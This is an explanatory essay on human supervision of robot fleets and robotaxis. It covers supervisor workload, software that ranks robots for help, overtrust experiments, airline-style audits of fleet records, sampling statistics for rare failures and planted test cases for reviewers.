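Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineering professor Philip Koopman, who thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut off the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and no number of agents would help. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists staffing ratios and operational resilience as separate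 elements of operations-centre design. The power failure supports this separation, because a ratio that works on an ordinary day may fail during an outage.

### Too much work and too little

Supervisors start to perform worse well before they are busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the staffing example, a staff of 70 exceeds 70 percent when each car requests help every half hour. On average 20 agents would still be free, so cars would rarely have to wait. A company that measured only waiting times might not notice that its agents were overworked.

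The 70 percent figure comes from simulations of particular tasks, so it is only a rough guide. It also doesn't account for the kind of work people are doing. In the 2008 drone experiment, one version of the software was supposed to reduce operators' workload by highlighting busy periods ahead and recommending changes to the schedule. When operators had nothing else to do, they tended to become absorbed in perfecting the schedule. This extra task looked useful, but drones that needed the operators' attention waited longer.

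Having too little to do causes different problems. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people spend four hours supervising several simulated vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task as time passed, but they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system, possibly because of practice. As with the Tesla drivers who answered attention warnings just in time, quick responses were not a sign of sustained attention.

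Four hours is short compared with some real shifts. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's remote-assistance staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Breaks help with tiredness, but they don't give people more to do while they're working.

A company with a fixed number of staff can't easily avoid both problems. If the company in the example hired 150 agents to handle a request from each car every ten minutes, they would be busy only 17 percent of the time when each car needed help once an hour. The company could call in extra agents for busy periods, or take cars off the road as Zoox does. It could also give idle agents other work that they can drop immediately.

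### Software that decides which robot gets help

When more robots need attention than there are people free, the supervisor or software has to set the order. Olsen and Goodrich compare taking each robot in turn to a security system that shows a guard one camera after another, which a fast intruder may slip past. If the supervisor chooses, she has to look through all the robots before she can help any of them. Software can rank the robots by need, but a poor measure of need may be worse than taking turns. If it ranks them by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even though it would be best to abandon it. The supervisor may also take longer to understand a robot's problem if she doesn't know why the software chose it.

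Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, combined this kind of ranking with training. In what they call interactive fleet learning, all the robots run the same control program, and the program trains on people's corrections. One correction can therefore improve every robot in the fleet. At each moment the system works as follows:

1. The software gives every robot a priority score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.
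2. A person who is already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.
3. Each free person goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping.
4. The person resets the robot if it is stuck, or steers it for a while if it isn't. The program then trains on the recorded steering.

Different versions of the method calculate the score differently. Hoque and colleagues' version ranks stuck robots first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots that are likely to get stuck. It estimates uncertainty by comparing several neural networks trained on different parts of the data, and the more their outputs differ, the higher the estimate. For an initial period, it leaves stuck robots where they are so that people spend their time teaching the others.

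In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the "return on human effort" of the alternatives. That measure is roughly the number of successes divided by the human time used. In a physical test, in which two people helped four robot arms push blocks, it did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason may be that people often choose between equally good moves. The robot then seems uncertain even though it doesn't need help.

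The simulated supervisors were computer programs. The method also assumes that supervisors always understand a robot's situation perfectly and lose no time when they switch between robots. In the drone experiment, lost awareness was the largest source of delay, so the simulations leave out what may be the main limit on real supervisors.

Return on human effort is also a risky target when failures can hurt people. Suppose one fleet has 1,000 successes with 100 hours of help, and another has 950 successes with 20 hours. The second fleet scores almost five times as high despite 50 more failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means a dropped block, but not if it means a collision. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that in safety-critical settings the goal could instead be to minimise such failures.

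Later work deals with some of these gaps. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) notes that workload and fatigue change how much help a person can give, so software that assigns supervisors must account for both. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that records where operators look while they watch several robots, then prompts them to say what drew their attention. Their gaze patterns varied, so a display that works for one supervisor may not suit another. *HECTOR* (2026) proposes a way to coordinate large mixed fleets and finds that researchers have still done little work on the interfaces people need to supervise them.

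### What supervisors stop seeing

Robots that learn from corrections should need fewer of them over time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, built this expectation into their system. Software predicts what a robot arm's cameras will show over the next few moments, and two detectors check the prediction. One looks for situations like those in which people previously intervened, and the other looks for unfamiliar scenes. If either finds one, the system calls a person. As people intervene less often in a task, the system raises the level of unfamiliarity at which it calls them.

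In the first of three rounds, people watched everything, and in the other two they watched only when the system called them. By the end, the arms' success rate without help, tested with the monitoring switched off, had risen by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on real tasks, so the robots themselves had improved. With help, the success rate was above 95 percent in both. But only five people acted as supervisors, and the tasks were slow, with mistakes that a person could easily correct.

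The method could go wrong in a company that doesn't run such separate tests. People who watch only when called can't intervene in a failure that the detectors miss. The system then treats the lack of intervention as evidence that the robot is doing well and calls people even less often. The robot would end up with too little supervision because its failures weren't recorded, just as a person might overtrust a robot after they stopped seeing its failures.

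This could mislead the supervisors too. Suppose a fleet fails 100 times in 10,000 trips, and the software calls a person for 90 of those failures. After an update, the fleet fails 20 times, and the software calls a person for 12.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100 | 20 |
| Failures that supervisors see | 90 | 12 |
| Failures that supervisors don't see | 10 | 8 |

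The update has made the fleet five times more reliable, but supervisors who judged by the number of requests would think it had become seven and a half times more reliable. The failures they don't see have fallen by only a fifth, and now make up 40 percent of all failures instead of 10 percent. The service is safer, but the number of requests is now a worse guide to how safe it is.

The kind of experience supervisors get also changes. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote-assistance interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. The company also trains its cars on routes that its agents have reviewed. Together, these facts suggest that the cars have learned to handle many of the obstacles themselves. An agent who became expert at guiding cars around parked lorries now spends most of her time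 on other problems, and may be out of practice when a car next needs help with a lorry.

A company could keep its supervisors better informed by sometimes showing them robots that have not asked for help. Of the rules Hoque and colleagues tested for assigning people to robots, only random assignment could send a person to a robot that was neither stuck nor, by the software's own estimate, in need of help. It produced less success for each hour of human time than their own method, so it makes sense for only part of the supervisors' time.

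In the staffing example with one request per car per hour, the agents could look at 2,880 random half-minute samples an hour, almost one per car, before they were busy 70 percent of the time. If one sample in 10,000 showed an unreported failure, the staff would find one about every three and a half hours, assuming they recognised it. Each agent would find one only about every 30 eight-hour shifts, so the company would have to show each discovery to all the other agents.

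## How a supervisor's presence affects other people's trust

A supervisor's presence may change how far other people trust a robot, even if the supervisor never intervenes. A pedestrian may step out in front of a delivery robot because they assume somebody is watching its cameras, and a manager may send it out on wet nights for the same reason. To test this directly, researchers have to show participants the same robot and vary only whether participants believe a person is supervising it. Few experiments do this, and most of those are small or involve software rather than robots. The famous experiments on overtrust show how readily people follow robots, but they weren't designed to measure the effect of supervision.

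### Do people comply more if they think a person is in control?

The most direct test is *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues. They invited 33 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, where a humanoid robot asked them to do several tasks, including filling a cat's bowl. If participants showed the robot a bottle labelled "diluted cleaning solution", it approved the bottle. An experimenter controlled the robot throughout. The researchers told 17 participants that the robot had an operator and showed them the control room. They told the other 16 that it acted by itself.

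| What participants did | Told it acted by itself | Told it had an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the robot an identity document | 81% | 71% |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 81% | 65% |
| Played Sudoku with it | 88% | 88% |
| Asked it for help with the puzzle | 63% | 76% |
| Danced with it | 44% | 47% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though with groups this small only a very large difference would have been. The supposedly autonomous robot scored higher on sincerity, one of four trust ratings, at 6.36 against 5.16. The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, but there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of four independent ratings will look significant by luck. The operator also came in to adjust the robot before each task, which may have made it seem less capable.

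Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested bystanders who didn't know they were in an experiment. A small wheeled robot waited at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and asked passers-by to let it in or out. A hidden operator controlled it, but of the 87 people who gave an opinion, 49 thought it was autonomous. This belief did not reliably predict whether people helped the robot. The odds of helping differed by a factor of 1.54 between those who thought it was autonomous and those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size.

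Of the people who thought somebody was controlling the robot, 61 percent spoke to it directly, compared with 33 percent of those who thought it was autonomous. This could matter on a pavement, where a wheelchair user who wrongly believes that an operator is listening may tell a robot to move and wait for it to obey.

Seeing a robot's operator may affect people's trust more than knowing that there is one. In *Seeing is Comforting*, Kraft and Smart (2016) simulated an Ebola treatment unit in which a remote-controlled robot cared for patients. The patients trusted the operator more when they could see the operator. However, trust in the operator could rise without changing what people think the robot can do.

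In all three studies, a person controls the robot. A supervisor who watches an autonomous robot might reassure people more, since both the robot and the supervisor would have to fail before anything went wrong. Or people might take the supervisor as a sign that the robot can't be trusted alone.

### Following a robot that staff had called broken

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the best-known experiment on overtrust. In it, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. With some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot, now brightly lit, pointed them to an exit at the back of the building.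 The doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. With only 13 people in that half, the true share who would refuse to follow a robot after it had guided them badly could still be as high as one in five.

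The researchers also ran smaller trials with other failures. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and a member of staff told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of the six people in that trial squeezed inside, two stood by the robot until researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Only one person outside the dark-room trial therefore left by the marked exit, so at most one of the people in those other trials who had been told that the robot had broken down ignored it.

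A person's warning therefore did not reliably correct overtrust. But the warning came before the emergency, and the robot was working when the volunteers next saw it, so they may have assumed somebody had fixed it. A supervisor who told them during the alarm not to follow the robot might have had more success. Following the robot was also less reckless than it sounds, because it was pointing to a real exit in every trial except the dark-room one.

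The experiment provides only indirect evidence about supervision. The volunteers didn't know that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. Most said afterwards that they had followed it because it seemed to know more than they did, or because nobody would program a robot to lead people astray. The second reason shows trust in the robot's designers rather than in anyone watching it. Robinette and his colleagues suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

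A robot's explanations can also make people more willing to follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a computer simulation in which a guide robot pointed one way while the crowd went another. Participants followed the robot more often if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. A message such as "an operator has checked this route" might have the same effect whether or not it was true, but the experiment did not test that.

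### What staged settings can't show

People in an experiment may trust the researchers rather than the robot. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, looked for signs of this in their own study. Forty people visited a supposed friend's home and met the friend's robot, which worked properly for some participants but misread others' choices and drove the wrong way. The robot then asked all of them to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with the friend's password. Participants trusted the faulty robot less than the working one but were about as willing to do what it asked.

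When the researchers asked why, 26 of the 40 (65 percent) said in effect that they were just following instructions. Eight (20 percent) mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have thought so, since nobody asked them about it. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they arguably believed there was a human supervisor who worked for a university and would not let them do real damage. If so, their compliance is weak evidence of overtrust in the robot, but it suggests that belief in a responsible person can make people less careful.

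The original report of the experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found that participants' willingness to obey the robot's requests depended on the task, for instance on whether they could undo the effects. People seem to consider the stakes to some extent even when a robot's mistakes don't put them off.

The dormitory study avoided part of this problem, because people met the robot before they knew about the research. But the robot was a novelty, and one student let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. Booth and colleagues also counted every successful entry as overtrust. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in, compared with 3 of 16 when it had no disguise. Some of those who admitted the disguised robot may have judged correctly that a cookie delivery was unlikely to hurt anyone. But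 less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves following people into buildings, and signs at the doors told them not to let strangers in.

### Announcing that a human oversees the system

In *Human oversight of AI*, published in In-Mind, the psychologist Markus Langer and two co-authors argue that human oversight can itself create unwarranted trust. They imagine two hospitals that use the same software to plan treatment. One follows the software's plans automatically, while at the other a doctor reviews them. Patients at the second hospital may assume that the doctor will catch mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the plan, listen to objections and answer for the result.

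Any of these assumptions may be wrong. A doctor who is less accurate than the software may be unable to spot its bad plans. A doctor who can't understand the software can't explain its plan, and one with no authority to change the plan can't act on an objection. Patients would then trust the second hospital more without being any safer there.

The argument assumes that a person's involvement raises trust and that the person often contributes little. Green's review of oversight policies and the pooled experiments on people working with AI give some support to the second assumption. Langer and his co-authors describe the evidence for the first as strong, but experimental results conflict.

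Naomi Aoki concluded from an online experiment, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, that public trust in AI depends partly on the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop". The results of *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) conflict with this. In its first experiment, people read identical investment reports with different labels. The labels had only small effects on how credible people found the report and none on how they invested. People found the report least credible when it was labelled "human-supervised AI", even less credible than when it was attributed to AI with no supervisor.

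A third study is harder to interpret. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Moritz Reis and colleagues gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and said that it came from a doctor, an AI or both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they were told an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. This shows that adding an AI to a doctor can reduce trust, but it doesn't rule out that adding a doctor to an AI increases it, which is the question that matters for supervision.

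The second experiment in the investment study may help explain why the results differ. Credibility depended mainly on whether people believed someone competent had reviewed the work before they saw it, which the label "human-supervised" may not convey. If this also holds for robots, saying that "a trained operator approves every road crossing" might reassure many more people than a vague statement that operators oversee a fleet. The more specific statement would also do more harm if the operator approved crossings without looking.

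None of these experiments tested managers. Green argues that oversight rules give policymakers a false sense of security, and the same could happen to managers in a company. A manager might allow robots out in heavy rain because supervisors are watching. The supervisors might assume that the manager wouldn't have allowed it unless the robots could cope, so neither would check whether they can.

### When two people check

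When two people check the same robot, each may check less because they expect the other to notice a problem. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put in less effort in a group. Diffusion of responsibility is a related effect in which everybody assumes that somebody else will act.

Suppose a supervisor working alone misses 40 percent of a robot's failures. Two such supervisors who checked independently would both miss only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). If each relaxed until they missed 63 percent, the pair would miss about 40 percent (0.63 × 0.63), and the company would be paying twice for the same safety. A manager who assumed the pair missed only 16 percent would be overtrusting them.

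In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks that used automated aids. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and to follow a wrong automated instruction when other information contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but didn't help them notice what the automation had missed.

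This result fits social loafing but doesn't prove it, because two people who wait for the same alarm will both do nothing if it fails to sound, however hard each is trying. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording how often each person checks the instruments when alone and when paired. If partners are loafing, a company could give each of them separate robots or separate parts of the scene. Partners who miss problems because they rely on the same alarm need different sources of information, such as the raw video for one and the software's assessment for the other.

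Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, raise the same concern about crews who watch military satellites around the clock. They suggest that shift work and the way crews work together may make social loafing worse, but they did not measure the effect in their review and call for more research. Uber had cut its test crews from two operators to one before the crash in Tempe. The crew experiment is a reason for caution about how much a second operator would have helped. However, a second person in a car can see that the first is looking at a phone, and the experiment did not measure that kind of error.

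Bystanders may also leave the problem to somebody else. In the dormitory study, groups admitted the undisguised robot 10 times out of 14, far more often than people on their own did. In 15 of the study's 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had staff and a security guard. One student ran to the guard, who knew about the study and let both the student and the robot in.

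The bomb figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Interviewers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns they had, but asked those who had refused why they refused. The first question prompts people to list dangers, which could explain why more of the helpers mentioned bombs. The difference was also not statistically significant. Groups may have helped more often for other reasons too, since many were laughing and enjoying the novelty.

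### Trusting robots too little

Reassurance could be useful if people start out too suspicious. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people routinely prefer worse human decisions to better automated ones. He cites studies in which patients chose a human provider even after researchers told them the human was less effective, and surveys in which more than three-quarters of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, Arizona's governor shut down the programme, but he announced no comparable change in response to crashes involving human drivers, which killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year.

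Some of his examples are weaker than others. The Arizona comparison uses totals, but human drivers covered far more miles than Uber's cars. He also cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance on, against one per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. Drivers use such systems largely on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and are supposed to supervise the car. The figure therefore measures how safe the car is with a person supervising it, and can't show that people are wrong to distrust the car alone.

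The studies of patients are better evidence, because they compare a person with a machine at the same task. But distrust depends on the setting. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) reports a study of more than 1,000 people who considered scenarios about online dating and shares. They were quite willing to accept an algorithm's decisions if they expected to benefit. Woods accepts that people sometimes rely on machines too much, even machines they distrusted at first. Much of his evidence concerns what people say they would choose, and someone who refuses a robot in a survey could still follow one in practice. The smoke experiment measured what people did with a robot in front of them.

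A person's involvement does not always overcome distrust. Woods cites a survey of over 2,000 patients in which only 36 percent would agree to robot-assisted surgery, although a surgeon normally controls the robot.

### When supervision justifies more trust

Supervision justifies more trust only to the extent that it makes the robot safer. The same reassurance can mislead one person and help another. Suppose a robotaxi would have 10 serious failures per million trips without supervision, and its supervisors prevent two of them. Two riders assume that supervisors prevent 90 percent of failures, but they disagree about how dangerous the car is by itself.

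| | Failures she expects without supervision | Failures she expects with supervision | Actual failures with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed rider | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Wary rider | 80 | 8 | 8 |

The announcement makes the well-informed rider overtrust the service, because she now expects an eighth of the real number of failures. The wary rider's estimate is now correct, but only because her two mistakes cancel out. If the company later removed the supervisors, the real number would rise from 8 to 10, while the wary rider's estimate would return to 80. She might then go back to driving herself, even if that was more dangerous.

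Separate evidence about the car and about its supervisors would help a wary rider more. A company could plant test failures in its supervisors' work and publish the share they caught. If it had also defined exactly what the supervisors were there to do, as Langer et al. recommend, it could give people a reason to believe it by making a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as how quickly an agent responds to a stopped car.

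### Hidden staff

Riders who don't know that people are helping a robot may credit the robot with those people's work. In a study in Berlin, 119 people rode in an automated shuttle with an operator on board. The researchers introduced the operator as a "minute-taker" so that the shuttle would seem to run without human help, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Passenger opinions of interactions with an automated vehicle* (2019). *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (2020) calls this person a "hidden steward". The deception let the researchers study reactions to a driverless ride while keeping the operator on board as a safeguard, but the passengers were judging a shuttle that only appeared to run without human help.

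The problem is milder when riders know the ride is supervised. Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020), in *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, surveyed riders of a shuttle at the University of Utah. Riders who had taken more trips reported somewhat better experiences, though the link was weak. Their experience was of riding with an operator on board, which may not be a good guide to riding without one.

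Remote staff are easier to overlook. Suppose a robotaxi would get stuck on one trip in 20 without help, but remote agents always resolve the problem before the rider notices. After 40 trips she has seen no trouble, although the car alone would probably have got stuck about twice. This hardly matters for an ordinary ride, because the service she is buying includes the agents, but it does matter when they can't help, as in the San Francisco power failure, or when she uses her experience to judge whether another company's car can manage without them.

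Riders' behaviour doesn't show what they believe. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door. He might have trusted the car, assumed somebody was watching over him, or simply been tired. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to watch the road, so falling asleep isn't by itself evidence of overtrust.

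Disclosing remote support could correct the belief that a car operates without human help, but a vague notice such as "remote staff support this vehicle" could lead people to believe that somebody watches the whole trip. A more useful notice would state whether anyone watches during normal driving, what prompts a person to look, whether that person can stop the car, and what happens if nobody answers. For delivery robots, the same information would have to reach people who never agreed to use the service. A pedestrian would learn more from a short label on the robot, such as "nobody is watching unless this light is on", than from a page on the company's website.

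## How periodic review of a fleet works

A fleet review can draw on everything the fleet did. A rider who has taken 40 quiet trips and a supervisor who has watched robots all summer in dry weather both judge a robot by the small part of its work they happened to see, but one review sample can cover many streets, hours and kinds of weather. Reviewers work after the event, so they don't have to react within seconds, but they also can't stop a robot that is about to hit somebody. They can find out how often robots and supervisors make mistakes if the company chooses the records well, provides enough of them and checks that reviewers notice the faults.

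### One review cycle, step by step

Airlines already run reviews of this kind, called line operations safety audits. An observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary scheduled flights and records the hazards the crew meets, the errors they make and how they handle both. Klinect, Murray and colleagues, who developed the method at the University of Texas, describe it in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (2003). A delivery-robot company could use much of this method in a monthly review of road crossings.

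The company starts by choosing the records, for example 1,000 crossings picked at random from the month's full list. The list has to include crossings with missing or damaged video. These count as unknown rather than clean, since whatever broke the camera may also have caused a failure.

An analyst then hides the outcome from the reviewers. They may judge a crossing too kindly if they know that a van stopped a metre short and nobody got hurt, or condemn a decision that was reasonable at the time if they know that it ended in a crash. Each reviewer first watches the video up to the moment the robot sets off, writes down whether it should go, and then sees the rest.

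A good outcome is weak evidence that a system worked correctly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society study, describes a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers found the error only when they went through the agent's steps. Similarly, a robot that crosses a road without detecting traffic may arrive safely only because the road happens to be empty.

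The reviewers judge each crossing against a written standard. The standard might count a crossing as a failure if the robot begins it when an approaching vehicle is less than six seconds away. It would also cover the supervisor's actions, such as whether she answered a request correctly. Airline observers use a standard form and typically train for five days, including two days of practice observations and a final session to make their judgements consistent. Each observes no more than about 15 flights, because writing up one flight can take three or four hours.

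Next, the company compares its reviewers. Suppose two of them independently judge the same 1,000 crossings. One reports 12 failures, the other reports 10, and 8 crossings are on both lists. They therefore agree on 8 of the 14 crossings that at least one of them reported. Their agreement across all 1,000 crossings is much higher, at 99.4 percent, because almost all crossings are uneventful.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12 failures, so she seems to catch two thirds. If that holds for all failures, the 10 she found imply a total of 15, one of which neither reviewer found. The estimate is too low if both overlook the same difficult cases, which they may well do. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same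 targets.

Some disagreements come from mistakes in the reports. In an airline audit, three to five people from different parts of the company go through the raw data together. They might delete a recorded pilot error if the callout that the observer marked as omitted isn't required by any procedure.

Finally, the company estimates the failure rate and chooses the next sample. If only 10 of the 1,000 crossings were on wet nights, it has learned almost nothing about crossings in those conditions and should review many more of them next month. Airlines usually repeat the whole audit after two or three years. Robot software changes much faster, so a robot company would have to repeat its audit sooner.

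Airline audits also depend on crews behaving normally in front of an observer, so observers record no names or flight numbers, and crews may refuse to take part. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot who had been disciplined for anything seen in more than 2,200 audited flights. Observation doesn't change how robots behave, but their supervisors might behave better than usual if the same review decides their bonuses.

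### Random samples and flagged records

Companies can also review records already flagged as suspicious. This finds far more faults per hour of work, but each way of choosing records misses some faults.

| How the company chooses records | What reviewers are likely to find | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Common faults, including silent ones | Faults too rare for the size of the sample |
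| The robot's own alarms | Trouble the software recognised | Trouble it didn't recognise |
| Hard braking | Late reactions | A robot that should have braked and didn't |
| Complaints | Events that upset somebody who knew where to complain | Near misses that nobody noticed |
| Supervisors' notes | Odd behaviour that a supervisor saw | Whatever the supervisor overlooked |

The last row applies to the crash in Tempe. Uber's test operators had a tablet for marking unusual events, such as a stopped school bus or a strange manoeuvre by the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator marked an event about 19 minutes before the crash and then didn't touch the tablet again. An operator can't mark events she doesn't see, so her notes are least complete for the periods when she isn't watching the road,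 which are the ones the company most needs to review.

Airlines have a similar problem with flight-data monitoring, in which software goes through the data from every flight. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (2020) describes the usual approach, which flags a flight when a measurement passes a preset limit. This misses any danger for which nobody has set a limit, so researchers have developed methods that learn what normal flights look like and flag the exceptions. These methods can find problems nobody thought of, but they may also flag safe flights, and in a fleet of robots they would treat a fault shared by every robot as normal.

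Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a month, 50 of which contain a serious fault. Alarms, hard braking and complaints together flag 1,000 trips, including 40 of the faulty ones. Reviewers who examine all the flagged trips can find 40 faults. If they examined 1,000 random trips a month instead, they would expect to find one fault every two months.

Reviewing only flagged trips would miss the 10 silent faults in unflagged trips and make the fleet look 20 percent safer than it is. Random review gives every fault some chance of being found, but it is unlikely to find the silent ones, which occur in only one of every 9,900 unflagged trips. A sensible company would use both methods and keep the results separate, since the 4 percent failure rate among flagged trips does not represent the fleet as a whole.

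### How many records are enough

If a fraction p of trips contain a fault, a randomly chosen trip is free of it with probability 1 − p. All of n independent trips are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that occurs in one of every 2,000 trips has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in 100 reviewed trips. Reviewers would have to check about 6,000 trips for a 95 percent chance that it appears. If they miss the fault half the times it appears, they need about 12,000 trips for the same chance of finding it. At ten minutes a trip, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

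If a company reviews n independent trips and finds no faults, the rule of three says it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of that size would be clean less than 5 percent of the time. The limit follows from the same formula. Setting the chance of an entirely clean sample, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent and solving for the failure rate p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

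So 100 clean trips are compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, which would be far too high for a robotaxi. A manager who took them as proof of safety would overtrust the robots because of the review. The 3/n limit applies only if there are no failures. With one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n. If reviewers catch only half the faults, each limit doubles.

Which records the company reviews matters as much as how many. The hypothetical delivery robot fails to detect a vehicle once in every 1,000 crossings on wet nights. If 1 percent of crossings are on wet nights, a random sample of 6,000 contains about 60 wet-night crossings and has only a 6 percent chance of including such a failure. If the company instead reviewed 3,000 wet-night crossings, half as many records, the chance would be 95 percent.

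### One operator's 73 runs and a fleet's 50,000

The NTSB's figures from Tempe show how little one person can learn from experience. The operator had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself, while Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times.

If nothing had gone wrong on any of her runs, the car could still have been failing on as many as 1 run in 24, by the rule of three. The same clean record over 50,000 runs would lower that limit to about 1 in 17,000. If the car made a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 runs, she would have had a 1.4 percent chance of seeing one, while the fleet's records would have contained about ten. Her confidence would have been a natural response to what she had seen, and only the pooled records could have corrected it.

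The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in self-driving mode, across all its test locations, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. Reviewers would have to decide which crashes and incidents to count as failures, since a car that brakes for no good reason can cause another driver to run into it.

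Some dangers should also be measured per encounter rather than per run. The car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. If a car on that route met somebody crossing like this once in 1,000 runs, the fleet's 50,000 runs would have included about 50 such encounters. Even if all 50 had gone well, the car's true failure rate in such encounters could still have been 6 percent.

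These calculations assume the software doesn't change. If Uber had changed it every 2,500 runs, only the latest 2,500 would have tested the current version, and a clean record would have put the limit at about 1 in 830 instead of 1 in 17,000. Older runs are still useful if an update didn't affect the relevant behaviour, but somebody has to establish that. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a consultant who works on underwater robots. Engineers had extended a robot's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later test, the 5-million-dollar vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

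They also assume that the trips are independent and resemble future ones. Fifty trips through the same badly mapped junction are closer to one test repeated 50 times than to 50 separate tests. A record from dry evenings is a poor basis for deciding about operation in rain.

The records must also contain the failures. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, mostly about software engineering, and concluded that trust based on results works poorly when failures are silent or feedback comes late. Small errors in the data can also hide a failure. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a mismatch between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looked plausible. If a robot's braking data and video were half a second out of sync, a late stop could look timely.

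### Planted test cases

Reviewers look for rare events, so they are prone to missing them, just as people who watch live are. A company needs to know what share of faults its reviewers catch before it can judge how far to trust a review that finds none. It can measure this by planting recordings with known faults among the ordinary ones.

Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was one of the added images. The system also records the added images that screeners miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores are too low.

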